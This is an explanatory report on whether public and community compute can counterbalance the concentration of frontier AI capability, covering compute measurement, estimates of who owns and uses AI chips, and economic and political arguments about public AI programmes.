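# Can public or community compute counterbalance the concentration of frontier AI capability?

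## What public and community compute are, and what counterbalancing would mean

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it, and a few large firms control most of those chips. Firms with access to compute on that scale build frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Public compute is compute that a government or public institution owns, buys or allocates for users outside those firms. Community compute is compute that companies donate to outside groups as chips, machine time or cloud credits, or that many separate owners provide by pooling their computers over the internet. Supporters of both hope that more groups will be able to build advanced AI, or at least check its builders' claims.

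### What compute does and how to measure it

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts text one small piece (a token) at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. The first and usually largest stage, pre-training, uses a very large body of text or other data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Developers also use compute for experiments, which include small trial runs, generating artificial training data and training whole models that they never release.

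OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Within research and development, only a small part of the spending goes to the final run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, a group that can pay for a model's final run may be far from able to pay for the work that led up to it.

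The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the organisation's database of models, sets out a rule of thumb for that total. To process one token, the model carries out about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then has to work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or another 4 FLOP. Hence:

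training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the active parameters count. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. So once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as the training run.

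*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a small model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. By the rule, its training compute was about 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹), or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large runs typically reach 30–50% of that peak, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. At 40%, the run would take about 755 days on a single H100, or a day on 755 of them in one data centre. Either way, it would take some 18,000 chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for a closely related chip, it would cost between $27,000 and $54,000.

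FLOP measure the amount of computation done. The common unit for the stock of chips available to an organisation is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which can matter as much as arithmetic speed for training a large model.

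### Where compute outside the large firms comes from

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of public programmes, defines public compute as compute that a government funds so that particular groups get access. This definition covers vouchers for commercial clouds as well as national supercomputers. Ownership still matters, because the owner of the machines usually has the final say over how they are used.

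A state that owns its machines has the final say over who uses them, as Britain does with its Isambard-AI supercomputer. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered researchers and companies between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours each, free of charge, from a total of up to 8 million. If the machine's chips match an H100, the largest award would be enough to repeat the Pluralis-8B run more than 70 times. Applicants review one another's proposals, and a partly random draw selects among the strong ones. A team from the national research funder and the responsible ministry makes the final decision and may pause any project to make room for urgent national needs.

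Other states buy time on commercial clouds or broker access to it. Under Britain's *Cloud access call* (2026), the ministry planned to pick about 20 small and medium-sized companies and give each up to £400,000 of credits to spend with approved providers. India brokers access on a larger scale. Private companies there supply more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, according to the government's press office, PIB. The government programme IndiaAI approves requests below 5,000 chip-hours automatically and sends bigger ones to a committee. An approval lapses if the user does not start within 30 days. In these arrangements the state chooses the users and can end the subsidy, while the provider keeps the hardware and the revenue.

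When a company donates compute, it sets the terms. Google's *FAQ* for its TPU Research Cloud says that approved applicants get free use of its AI chips "on a temporary basis". In return, they must publish their work in some form, send Google detailed feedback and follow its AI principles. A donor has less control when it gives money or equipment to another organisation than when it lends time on its own cloud. The chipmaker Nvidia is providing $77 million, alongside $75 million from the US science agency NSF, for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research group. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the project has had its own working cluster since May 2026, which a cloud company helps to manage. Donated machines can also run finished models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) gives the example of the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit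 that coordinates donated compute in several countries so that people can use publicly built models for free.

Pooled compute has no single owner who could shut it down. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines helped train Pluralis-8B, most of them with consumer graphics chips on ordinary internet connections. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Owners could leave at any moment, and the run continued because several machines held copies of each part of the model. The organisers still kept some control through a central service, the Authorizer, which admitted each machine and assigned it to the part of the model that was short of capacity. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger run that anyone could join without approval, though the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A validator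 program tested whether each participant's contribution improved the model and chose which contributions to use. Being free to join such a run therefore does not give participants a say in what it trains.

Users of public compute usually don't have that say either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses this to distinguish public provision from a true commons, in which the people who depend on a resource can change the rules for its use. He classes the US and European programmes as public provision because administrators decide who is eligible and how much each user gets. Britain's peer review is slightly closer to a commons because applicants judge proposals, but they do so under rules they did not write.

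### Open-weight, fully open and community models

How much outsiders gain from compute depends partly on how the builders release the resulting model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Users can run and adapt it without the developer's permission, but they can't learn from the download what data went into the model or how the training went. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or a full account of that data. The Allen Institute's Olmo models are fully open, and the institute also publishes intermediate versions from different stages of training. It argues that groups who can read its results need not repeat its exploratory work, which it estimates can take up to 82% of a training effort.

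A community model is an open model built by a non-profit, academic or volunteer group. One example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model built by BigScience, an international research collaboration. BigScience trained it on a national supercomputer using a public grant of compute, and released it under a licence with conditions on responsible use. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B is open-weight but is not a community model, because a large firm built it.

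A model trained on shared compute can still be closed. In the system that Avraham and colleagues propose, each participant holds only one slice of the model, and a planned extension would make it impossible to extract the whole model from the network. This is meant to let contributors earn money from what they have trained together. Garrido-Merchán regards closed models of this kind as a failure of the commons idea because they have "redistributed effort without redistributing power". Avraham and colleagues could answer that without some return to contributors, there would be no large pool of compute to govern. They disagree about whether the benefits should go to the people who supply the machines or to everyone outside the large firms.

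### Four meanings of "counterbalance"

People who hope that public or community compute will counterbalance the large firms can have quite different outcomes in mind, and evidence for one outcome may be irrelevant to another.

The most demanding test is parity, which requires that outsiders be able to train a model as capable as the best in existence. Parity depends on how much compute one group can bring together for a single project, including experiments as well as the final training run. The capability outsiders must match also keeps rising while they work.

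The share test is whether outsiders hold a substantial part of the world's compute. Applying it requires deciding who counts as an outsider and whether "hold" means own or use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply, but much of the rest belongs to the same few cloud companies, not to public or community bodies. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculated that the main US public programme offered roughly 5,000 H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.7 million.

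A country could do well on share and still fail on parity, because public programmes normally divide their machines among many users. Under the British call, no project could receive more than about a sixth of the budget. *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes how public projects built working models for particular languages but split limited resources so finely that none had enough compute for a frontier model.

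A third possibility is that outsiders never catch up but obtain each capability soon after the firms do. This lag test is easier to meet than parity because followers can use less compute on experiments. Denain and Wu give three reasons: ideas spread through papers and rumour, followers can train on a leading model's output, and knowing that something is possible helps a research team decide where to look. If this advantage is large, followers should use a bigger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, so the size of the advantage remains unknown from three companies' figures.

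Covenant-72B shows that a model can arguably pass the lag test while failing the parity test. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half the amount that the same rule gives for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues compared the two models on seven standard benchmarks. Covenant-72B scored higher on two, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where it got 67.1% against 65.6%. It scored lower on the other five, by margins from under one point to more than five. The pooled run thus came close to matching a model that Meta had released in July 2023, but the report on Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026. That delay of less than three years passes the lag test if one considers it short. Covenant-72B still fails the parity test, because the frontier had moved far beyond LLaMA-2-70B by then.

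The scrutiny test is met if outsiders can independently examine the firms' systems and claims, even if they cannot build rival models. This requires compute because many claims about a large model take a lot of it to check. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge" what developers say about frontier systems, even if they are legally free to try. But an examiner needs much less compute than a competitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, while OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. With those resources the institute could not pass the parity or the share test, but it tests leading models before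 their release, which is a large part of what the scrutiny test requires. It can do this because it works closely with the companies it examines and so gets access to unreleased models. Without such access, a university with a far bigger computer could study only what the firms had chosen to release.

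## Counts of who owns and uses AI compute

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from company announcements, chipmakers' sales and the power capacity of data centres. Their figures differ partly because some researchers count machines, while others count owners or users.

### Public and private supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. They included a machine if it was on a single campus, contained chips suited to training AI and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. They classed machines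 owned by companies as private and those owned by governments or universities as public. The mixed category covered machines with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

In 2019 companies owned just under 40% of the total performance in this sample and public bodies about 60%. By 2025 companies owned about 80% and public bodies about 15%. The performance of the leading company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9), compared with 1.9-fold (1.6 to 2.2) for the leading public ones. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, had 22% of the performance of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus.

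If both growth rates continue, the ratio of public to private leading systems changes each year by a constant factor:

ratio next year = ratio this year × 1.9 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.70 × ratio this year

At a factor of 0.70 a year, the ratio roughly halves every two years. El Capitan's 22% would become about 11% for the leading public machine of March 2027 and between 5% and 6% for that of March 2029. Within the confidence intervals, the halving time ranges from about 14 months, with the slowest public growth and the fastest private growth, to more than five years with the opposite combination.

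The shares are less certain than the trend. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, so one extra machine can shift the percentages noticeably. They also think they found a larger proportion of government machines than of company machines, because governments publish more about their projects. If the sample included every public machine in the world, public bodies would own 15% of a sample that is itself 10–20% of the total, or 1.5–3% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. The true public share in 2025 probably lay between that and 15%.

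The largest individual machines are easier to count. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, had 27,648 Nvidia chips in January 2019, the most of any of the ten fastest machines. Frontier, at the same laboratory, was the leading system in June 2022 with about 38,000 chips, and Colossus had 200,000 by March 2025. These counts understate the growth in computing power because newer chips are much faster. At 16-bit precision, Summit equalled about 3,500 H100s and Frontier about 14,600. El Capitan, with 22% of Colossus's computing power, equalled about 44,000.

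Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Britain's Dawn has about 1,024 Intel chips, according to a written parliamentary answer by the responsible minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither number changed between July 2025 and April 2026. If each Isambard-AI chip is as powerful as an H100, the machine has more than one and a half times the computing power Summit had, with a fifth as many chips.

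Pilz and colleagues found about 50,000 H100e in the European Union in March 2025, including company-owned machines, compared with 850,000 in the United States. Japan's best-known public machine, Fugaku, comes close to Microsoft's Eagle on the equation-solving test behind the Top500 ranking. But Fugaku has no graphics chips or similar accelerators, and at the 8-bit precision used for H100e it is equivalent to only about 2,200 H100s, compared with about 14,700 for Eagle. India's subsidised pool has roughly as many chips as Frontier, but private companies own them, so a count by owner would class them as private.

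From 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest reported training runs needed. El Capitan, with 22% of Colossus's performance, would therefore have had about twice what the largest run required. So in early 2025 the US government owned enough hardware in one place for the final training run of a frontier model, but not for the experiments before it. Even the final run would have required turning away all other users for months.

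### Owners of the world's chips

Epoch AI bases its ownership data on chip sales rather than counts of machines. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. By this estimate, five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier version put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the rise is more certain than the exact share.

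Sales data miss fewer chips than lists of known machines do, but they are less useful for identifying public owners. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, whether state or private, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Elsewhere, it counts governments and universities that buy their own chips as "Other". In these data, public bodies own at most the 29% not held by the five hyperscalers, and that share also includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and China's technology firms.

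Some governments may soon own far more compute without offering much of it to outside groups. Epoch AI classes several of the largest planned supercomputers on its list as jointly public and private. One is a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati firm, plans to build and then run with US companies. A very rough estimate from its full planned power of 5 gigawatts is that it could hold about 20 million H100e, about as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Counting by owner would put part of such a site in the public sector even if companies used all of it.

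### Users of the chips

When a developer rents chips, the ownership data assign them to the cloud company, so who owns compute can differ greatly from who uses it. Anthropic, for example, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its IPO filing also contains plans for its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If the company carries them out, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could fall without any compute reaching public or community users.

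In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five US developers used at the end of 2025. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
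| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed its power capacity. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), reported 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this power into a number of chips. Epoch AI's model has a median capacity of 1,950 megawatts, after allowing for rounding and for doubt about what OpenAI meant by capacity. It assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, while the newer GB200 draws about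 2,090 watts but performs as many operations as 2.5 H100s. Spreading the power over the mix gives 1.74 million H100e. To check this, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the market price of chip time and got 1.64 million.

The other estimates need more guesswork. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, and this one fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. The Google DeepMind estimate starts from the roughly 4.98 million H100e that Google owned. An estimated 69% of that compute was running, and DeepMind used perhaps 46% of the running portion. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds, because Google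 doesn't say how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long new chips take to go into service. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if the delay between sale and use is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The five developers' share is 38% with the three-month delay and 51% with the six-month delay, so it is probably, but not certainly, less than half.

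Compute outside the five developers is already in use. Meta and Google use large amounts to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Other chips run open-weight models, generate images and video, or serve biology and robotics. The developers may also take over more of this compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the operating total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

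The newest figures partly match that illustration. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending is only a rough guide to how much compute a company uses, since chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

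### Research, inference and the British comparison

It is fairer to compare a public research machine with the compute a developer uses for research and development than with its total compute, which includes chips that answer users' questions in products like ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. In 2025 R&D's share fell to about half, although R&D compute rose to about $8 billion, or some 900,000 H100 equivalents.

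The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess that a reported $1 billion of research costs was one of two yearly instalments. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a growing developer need not shift its compute towards inference as OpenAI did. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and that, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

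Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, counted as one H100e each, come to 0.31% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025:

5,448 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 0.0031

Across Epoch AI's range for OpenAI the result runs from 0.25% to 0.44%. Against OpenAI's R&D compute alone it is about 0.6%.

The British government plans to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Narayan's answer does not give the starting point, but if it is a machine of Isambard-AI's size, the target is about 109,000 H100e. That is 6.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and slightly more than the 103,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2023.

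Britain's planned twentyfold expansion means growth of about 2.1-fold a year if it takes four years from the end of 2025, or 1.8-fold a year if it takes five. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If that growth slowed to 2.7-fold a year, the rate for leading company machines, OpenAI would have about 143 times as much compute after five years, and the expanded British machines would equal only 0.04% of it. They would gain on OpenAI over those five years only if the company's compute grew by less than about 1.8-fold a year. The world's compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which is also faster than the British plan, so Britain's public share of the global stock would shrink unless that growth slowed considerably.

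The expansion would still make a large difference in absolute terms. At 40% of peak speed, the whole of Isambard-AI could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is within Epoch AI's range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final training run of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The expanded system could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, enough for at least seven such runs. Britain could then train a model of that size and still leave most of the capacity to other researchers. If the firms keep growing faster, this would not be progress on parity or share, but it would greatly widen what an outside group could build or check.

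### Why chip totals can mislead

H100e are based on a chip's peak speed, and the gap between that speed and the work the chip does in practice changes over time. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A public centre with older chips and software may therefore fall further behind in useful work than its H100e total suggests.

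The machines at the two ends of the comparison also do different work. Summit and its contemporaries served many scientific fields, and chip counts don't show how many hours went to AI. Counting a whole public machine as AI compute therefore overstates the public sector's total by including work such as climate models and physics simulations. Private counts have the same problem, but Epoch AI tries to exclude Meta's and Google's advertising systems from its estimates of use, while nobody has made a similar deduction for the public machines.

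Counts by owner err the other way, understating public use, when universities or agencies rent chips from cloud companies, because those chips are counted as private. Pilz and colleagues doubt that renting closes much of the gap for academics, who can rarely afford more than a few thousand chips even for a short time.

Announcements inflate counts of both public and private compute. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts only Nvidia chips, separates chips already deployed from those being installed or only announced. Without that distinction, a reader could compare Britain's target for 2030 with OpenAI's chip count in 2025 and conclude that the public sector was catching up.

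## Economic and political arguments that public compute changes little, and the replies

Public compute is a small and probably shrinking share of the world's compute, but that alone does not mean it achieves little. Economists, engineers and political theorists have given other reasons to expect little from it, most of which would still apply if governments bought several times as many chips.

### Followers and a moving frontier

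Training a model to a fixed standard becomes cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A model with 93% accuracy on it cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips had come to perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. In the paper's notation, i dollars buy b = f_h(i) operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b). Hence:

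p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time. The sum needed for a given performance therefore falls, and more groups can afford it, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect. Any given sum also buys a better model than before. This is the performance effect, and it helps the richest developers as much as anyone else. A sceptic about public compute can argue from the two effects as follows:

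1. Rising efficiency lets followers reach today's best capability later and for less money.
2. Meanwhile, the same efficiency takes the leaders, with their larger budgets, to better capabilities.
3. Public compute still leaves followers with far less compute than the leaders have.
4. So followers who rely on public compute will stay behind, and each capability they gain will be one that the leaders have already surpassed.

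How far behind they stay depends on growth rates. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. Suppose also that the follower's effective compute, meaning its operations multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grows g-fold each year. The follower reaches today's frontier after t years, when g multiplied by itself t times equals R:

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

A gap of R = 1,000 is roughly the gap between OpenAI at the end of 2025 and a group with 1,740 H100s, about a third of Isambard-AI. If the follower's budget never grows, its g comes from efficiency alone. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the operations per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or 1.41-fold a year. The compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, a 2.52-fold improvement a year. Multiplying these rates gives g = 3.56 and a wait of 5.4 years. Two price comparisons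 in the same paper suggest this g is about right. The fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years is 3.8-fold a year. The company Mosaic matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, two years later for a tenth of its cost, which is 3.2-fold a year.

Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025) reports a higher value from a 2024 talk by the economist Anton Korinek, who said effective training compute was growing tenfold a year. With g = 10, the wait is exactly three years. But a follower could sustain that rate only by using about four times as much compute every year, on top of the gains from better algorithms. A follower whose compute grew 1.9-fold a year, like that of the leading public machines, would have a g of 4.8 and wait 4.4 years.

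All three results assume that growth rates hold and that the follower puts as large a share of its compute into one training run as the leader did. They also assume that the follower learns of better algorithms as soon as the leader does, which has become less realistic. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. But when a leader releases a model's weights, followers get that model's capabilities without waiting or training anything.

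By the time the follower arrives, the frontier has moved. If the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year, the follower will reach the frontier of T years from now after a delay of

delay = ln(R) ÷ ln(g) + T × (ln(G) ÷ ln(g) − 1)

counted from the moment the leader gets there. When both grow at the same rate, the bracket is zero and the delay never changes. With G = 10 and g = 3.56, each year of progress at the frontier adds another 0.8 years to the delay. The leaders would then be pulling away in time as well as in compute.

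The usual reply is that many users need a model that is good enough and don't care whether someone else has a better one. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. A voice interface with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. The same is true of much of the work that public programmes pay for. If a model can accurately transcribe court hearings in a minority language, the court loses nothing if a company owns a stronger model.

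Rank does matter wherever a model's value lies in beating someone else's. Pilz, Heim and Brown name financial trading, litigation and the competition for audiences. Rank also matters in computer security, where a hospital that defends itself with five-year-old capability may face attackers who have the newest. It matters for studying new dangers too, because these usually appear first in the leaders' models, and outsiders who examine only what they can train themselves will find them years late. Even where performance on a task has a ceiling and followers catch up, the leader may have locked in its customers by then, for instance by building its model into a search engine or office suite they already use.

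The argument therefore rules out parity on a modest budget. It does not establish that public compute changes little, because the same formula shows how much a grant can shorten a group's wait for today's frontier. With g = 3.56, a grant that multiplies the group's compute by ten cuts that wait from 5.4 years to 3.6. This is a large gain for a medical researcher but may be worth nothing to a trading firm. But Pilz, Heim and Brown stress that whatever brings useful capabilities to more people sooner also brings dangerous ones to them sooner.

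### Fixed costs and the money for the next model

The catch-up formula takes budgets as given. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, ask what determines them. A developer pays a large fixed cost to pre-train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each kind of use, and a low variable cost every time someone uses it. Leaving the adaptation aside, with fixed cost F, variable cost v per unit and q units served:

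average cost = F ÷ q + v

The compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, a price thought to be close to its own cost. These figures come from different companies, but together they give a sense of scale. A developer with both costs would spend an average of $140 per million tokens if it produced a trillion tokens, and $11.30 if it produced a hundred trillion. One model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer with many kinds of customers can spread the fixed cost further.

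Fixed costs have risen fast as well. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year. Suppose developers together earn M above their running costs, and each must pay F to stay at the frontier. The market then supports at most M ÷ F developers. If F grows 3.1-fold a year for three years and M stays the same, a market that could support thirty developers can support only one. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They add that M is growing too, and that nobody knows which will grow faster.

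The argument applied to public compute is that staying at the frontier requires paying a rising fixed cost again and again. Companies pay it with revenue from their last model or with money from investors who hope for later profits. A public laboratory that gives its models away earns nothing and attracts no investors, so it would soon fall behind even if a government matched the companies once.

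The AI market in 2024 did not behave much like a natural monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that users rated above the original GPT-4, and several were free to download. In head-to-head comparisons, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. The leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs, so current sales could hardly have funded the next generation of models, and investors funded it instead. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which is good evidence that newcomers can enter, but only if they have as much money as Musk was willing to spend. Korinek and Vipra warn, however, that early internet platforms competed at a loss for years before a few survivors took the market.

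A second reply is that the same cost structure supports government intervention. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and Korinek and Vipra note that users therefore benefit most if it is free. High fixed costs and low variable costs are the textbook reason for public ownership or regulation of water and electricity networks. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue for government intervention on the basis of machine learning's natural-monopoly features.

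Economies of scale limit how many developers can work at the frontier, but those developers need not all be companies. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a single, very large public project in principle, though a government would have to roughly triple its spending every year to keep the project at the frontier. The argument is sound when a public budget is divided among hundreds of small awards and the aim is a frontier model.

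### Staff, data and the chips to serve users

Chips are of little use to a model builder who lacks specialists, data or a way to serve the finished model. If these are as scarce as chips, supplying only chips shifts the bottleneck to them.

The sharpest exchange on this point followed *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at a US law school. Sitaraman and Pascal call for utility-style regulation of the companies and a "public option" for AI, meaning data centres, data sets and models that the government owns and runs alongside the private ones. They consider the existing US programme for researchers too small and "not truly public". They want the government to hire AI specialists instead of contracting the work out, and they expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build systems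 for public purposes and judge what companies offer to sell.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers for the government and on AI infrastructure in industry, calls staffing the biggest hurdle and says affordable AI experts do not exist. A government can train its own, he argues, but they will notice that companies value their skills more highly. He expects a net outflow of talent from government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He calls building frontier models for safety research in competition with the largest companies "not tractable, full stop," and also objects that most of the money for a public option would go into duplicating infrastructure that companies already have.

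He would have the government work with industry instead. The US national laboratories already rely on contractors to run their sites and on computer makers to build their machines, and much of the software for training AI is open source, so public bodies can help to develop it. Britain's AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models, which is some evidence that partnership can work for safety research. Companies can withdraw from partnerships, but Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political difference. In 2025, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf was a business customer, not a government, so the case does not quite answer Lockwood's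 question, but it shows that a supplier can cut off a model that a customer's product depends on.

Advocates of public AI have a general answer to the staffing problem. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends recruiting technical people into government and training existing civil servants. Korinek and Vipra's account of why specialists leave universities may offer a better answer. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, and one attraction was access to compute, which companies use as a recruiting tool. If so, the shortages of compute and staff are linked, and a public machine large enough for interesting work would keep some people out of industry. How many would stay despite the lower pay is an empirical question.

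Data follow a similar pattern. Large companies can train on what people post on their platforms, while many publishers have blocked everyone's data-collecting programs. Korinek and Vipra cite one count in which 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's. Governments also hold large collections of data, which Sitaraman and Pascal want to organise for training. Developers can also make up for a shortage of data by using more compute to generate artificial data. Feedback from users helps the companies, but Korinek and Vipra do not think it is the main source of quality gains. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from users can even favour the firm that is behind, if extra data lose value quickly enough.

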